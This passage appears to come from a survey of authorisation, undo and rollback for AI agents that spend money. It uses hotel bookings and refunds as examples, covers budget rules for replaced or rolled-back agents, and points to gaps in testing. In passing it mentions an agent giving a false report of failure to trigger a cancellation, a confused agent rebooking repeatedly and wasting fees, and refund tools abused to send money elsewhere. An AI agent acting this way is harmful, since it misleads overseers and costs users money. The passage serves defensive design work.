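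Fresh approval lets the user decide to keep the room. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* gives a harder example. A user's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. The security software stops the task, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or accepted the demand to save the money. No undo token could recover the deposit, so the paper proposes asking the user before stopping, with a short summary of what is done, undone, pending and irreversible.

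The user may be asleep when an undo needs their authorisation. Suppose the user is available for eight consecutive hours a day, the failure comes at a random time, and the cheap cancellation period ends two hours later. The user would miss the deadline in 58% of cases.

For the $40 cancellation, an undo token seems the best choice, because the cost is small and known in advance. Fresh approval is better when the fee is large or the user might reasonably want to keep the booking. A standing policy can cover cheap cancellations that have no undo token.

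### When the refund is the theft

A refund is also a payment. Suppose a shop's agent can refund a $500 sale, and the refund tool lets the caller choose the account. Permission to undo the sale is then permission to send $500 to anyone. An undo therefore needs limits of its own:

| Limit | Rule | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Refund one named payment, to the account that paid | An attacker sends the money elsewhere |
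| Amount | All refunds together can't exceed the original payment | Several partial refunds add up to more than $500 |
| Number of uses | One completed undo for each action | A retry refunds the customer twice |
| Deadline | The permission ends with the task or the cancellation period | A guest stays at the hotel and then gets a refund |

The limit on uses needs a lasting record, like the one Xu and colleagues keep for ordinary approvals. The limit on the target is especially useful with RAC, Perera and colleagues' recovery system, because RAC sometimes relies on a model to fill in a cancellation's details. If the log contains two hotel bookings, the model might choose the wrong one. A gateway that checks the target would refuse the mistaken cancellation.

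These limits don't stop an attacker who wants the cancellation itself, perhaps to get the last room in the hotel. The recovery service should therefore look for evidence of the failure, such as the car company's refusal in the gateway's log, rather than rely on the agent's statement.

Repeated undoing can also waste money while staying within every limit in the table. If each refund goes back into a $1,000 budget, a confused agent could book and cancel the $400 room 16 times and lose $640 in fees. A cap on total fees for the whole task would prevent most of this loss.

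A refund may also leave the buyer with the goods. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a refund changes the payment record but not what the seller has delivered. If an agent buys access to a database and then gets its money back, the access key may still work. The paper's rule is to count that access as live until there is reliable evidence, beyond the agent's word, that the key is gone or permanently blocked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a refund can't reverse an unauthorised disclosure either.

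Easy undo might make mistakes more common. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* suggests that developers may check users' intentions less carefully if software quietly cleans up the errors. It proposes that every undo should count against the reputation of the agent that made it necessary. The effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it in systems with several agents.

### When an agent is replaced or rolled back

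A long task can outlast the agent as well as its token. The operator may install a new version, split the work between two copies or return to an older version after a fault. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, set rules for these cases. For budgets, the main one is

```
total spent so far + remaining budgets of all active agents
    <= original budget
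```

If the first agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 budget, its replacement gets at most $100, and two replacements must share that $100. The system deactivates the old agent in the same database step that activates the new one, so they never have authority at the same time. If the operator revokes an agent, every later version that depends on that agent's authority also loses authority and can continue only under a new, independent grant.

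Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a rolled-back agent counts as a new agent, even if its code is identical to an earlier version. It needs new authorisation, and money already spent still counts against its budget. Otherwise, rolling back to before a $400 hotel booking would let the agent spend the $400 again while the hotel kept the first payment. A rollback in the Five-Plane architecture instead restores the agent's earlier chain of permissions. That could bring back a permission that the system had since narrowed, so Zhu and Wang's rule seems safer.

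Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, and it made the intended decision in all of them. A simplified alternative that checked each new agent separately got 29 right. In one error, it let two copies each inherit a share that only one should have had. The prototype also never left both agents active, or both inactive, in 16 deliberate crashes during a replacement. Zhu and Wang chose the cases and wrote the alternatives, so the tests show that the prototype follows its rules, but not how often real systems break them.

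Their guarantees don't cover compensation, so the rules don't settle who cancels a hotel that the old agent booked. If the old agent held the undo token, that agent could no longer use it, and its replacement might never have received it. A recovery service avoids this because it stays in place when the agent changes. The budget rule also limits repeated booking and cancelling. Since refunds don't automatically restore the budget, a $1,000 budget covers only two $400 bookings, and the user has to approve any more.

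### Undo after the permission has lapsed

Researchers have hardly tested any of this. *Always-On Agents*, the June 2026 survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and none that reported how often recovery succeeded, or what resources it took, after an agent's stored state became corrupted. It also found no benchmark for the hotel problem, where a tool's action has to be undone after the authority behind it has lapsed.

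Even the figure of 27 is generous, because it combines three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. The survey describes the last as the rarest. The collection isn't exhaustive, and interest is growing. None of the works from before 2025 offered rollback, but 9.5% of those from 2026 did. Santos-Grueiro published tests of withdrawn permission in July, but they involved agents attempting new actions rather than a service trying to undo an earlier one.

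A useful test would book a room, let the token expire or revoke the agent, and then make a later step fail. It would check whether the right service cancelled the right booking once, within the fee limit, and whether a false report of failure could trigger the same cancellation. It would also need to cover several kinds of provider. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that services differ in what they offer for recovery, so a method that works with one hotel may fail with another.
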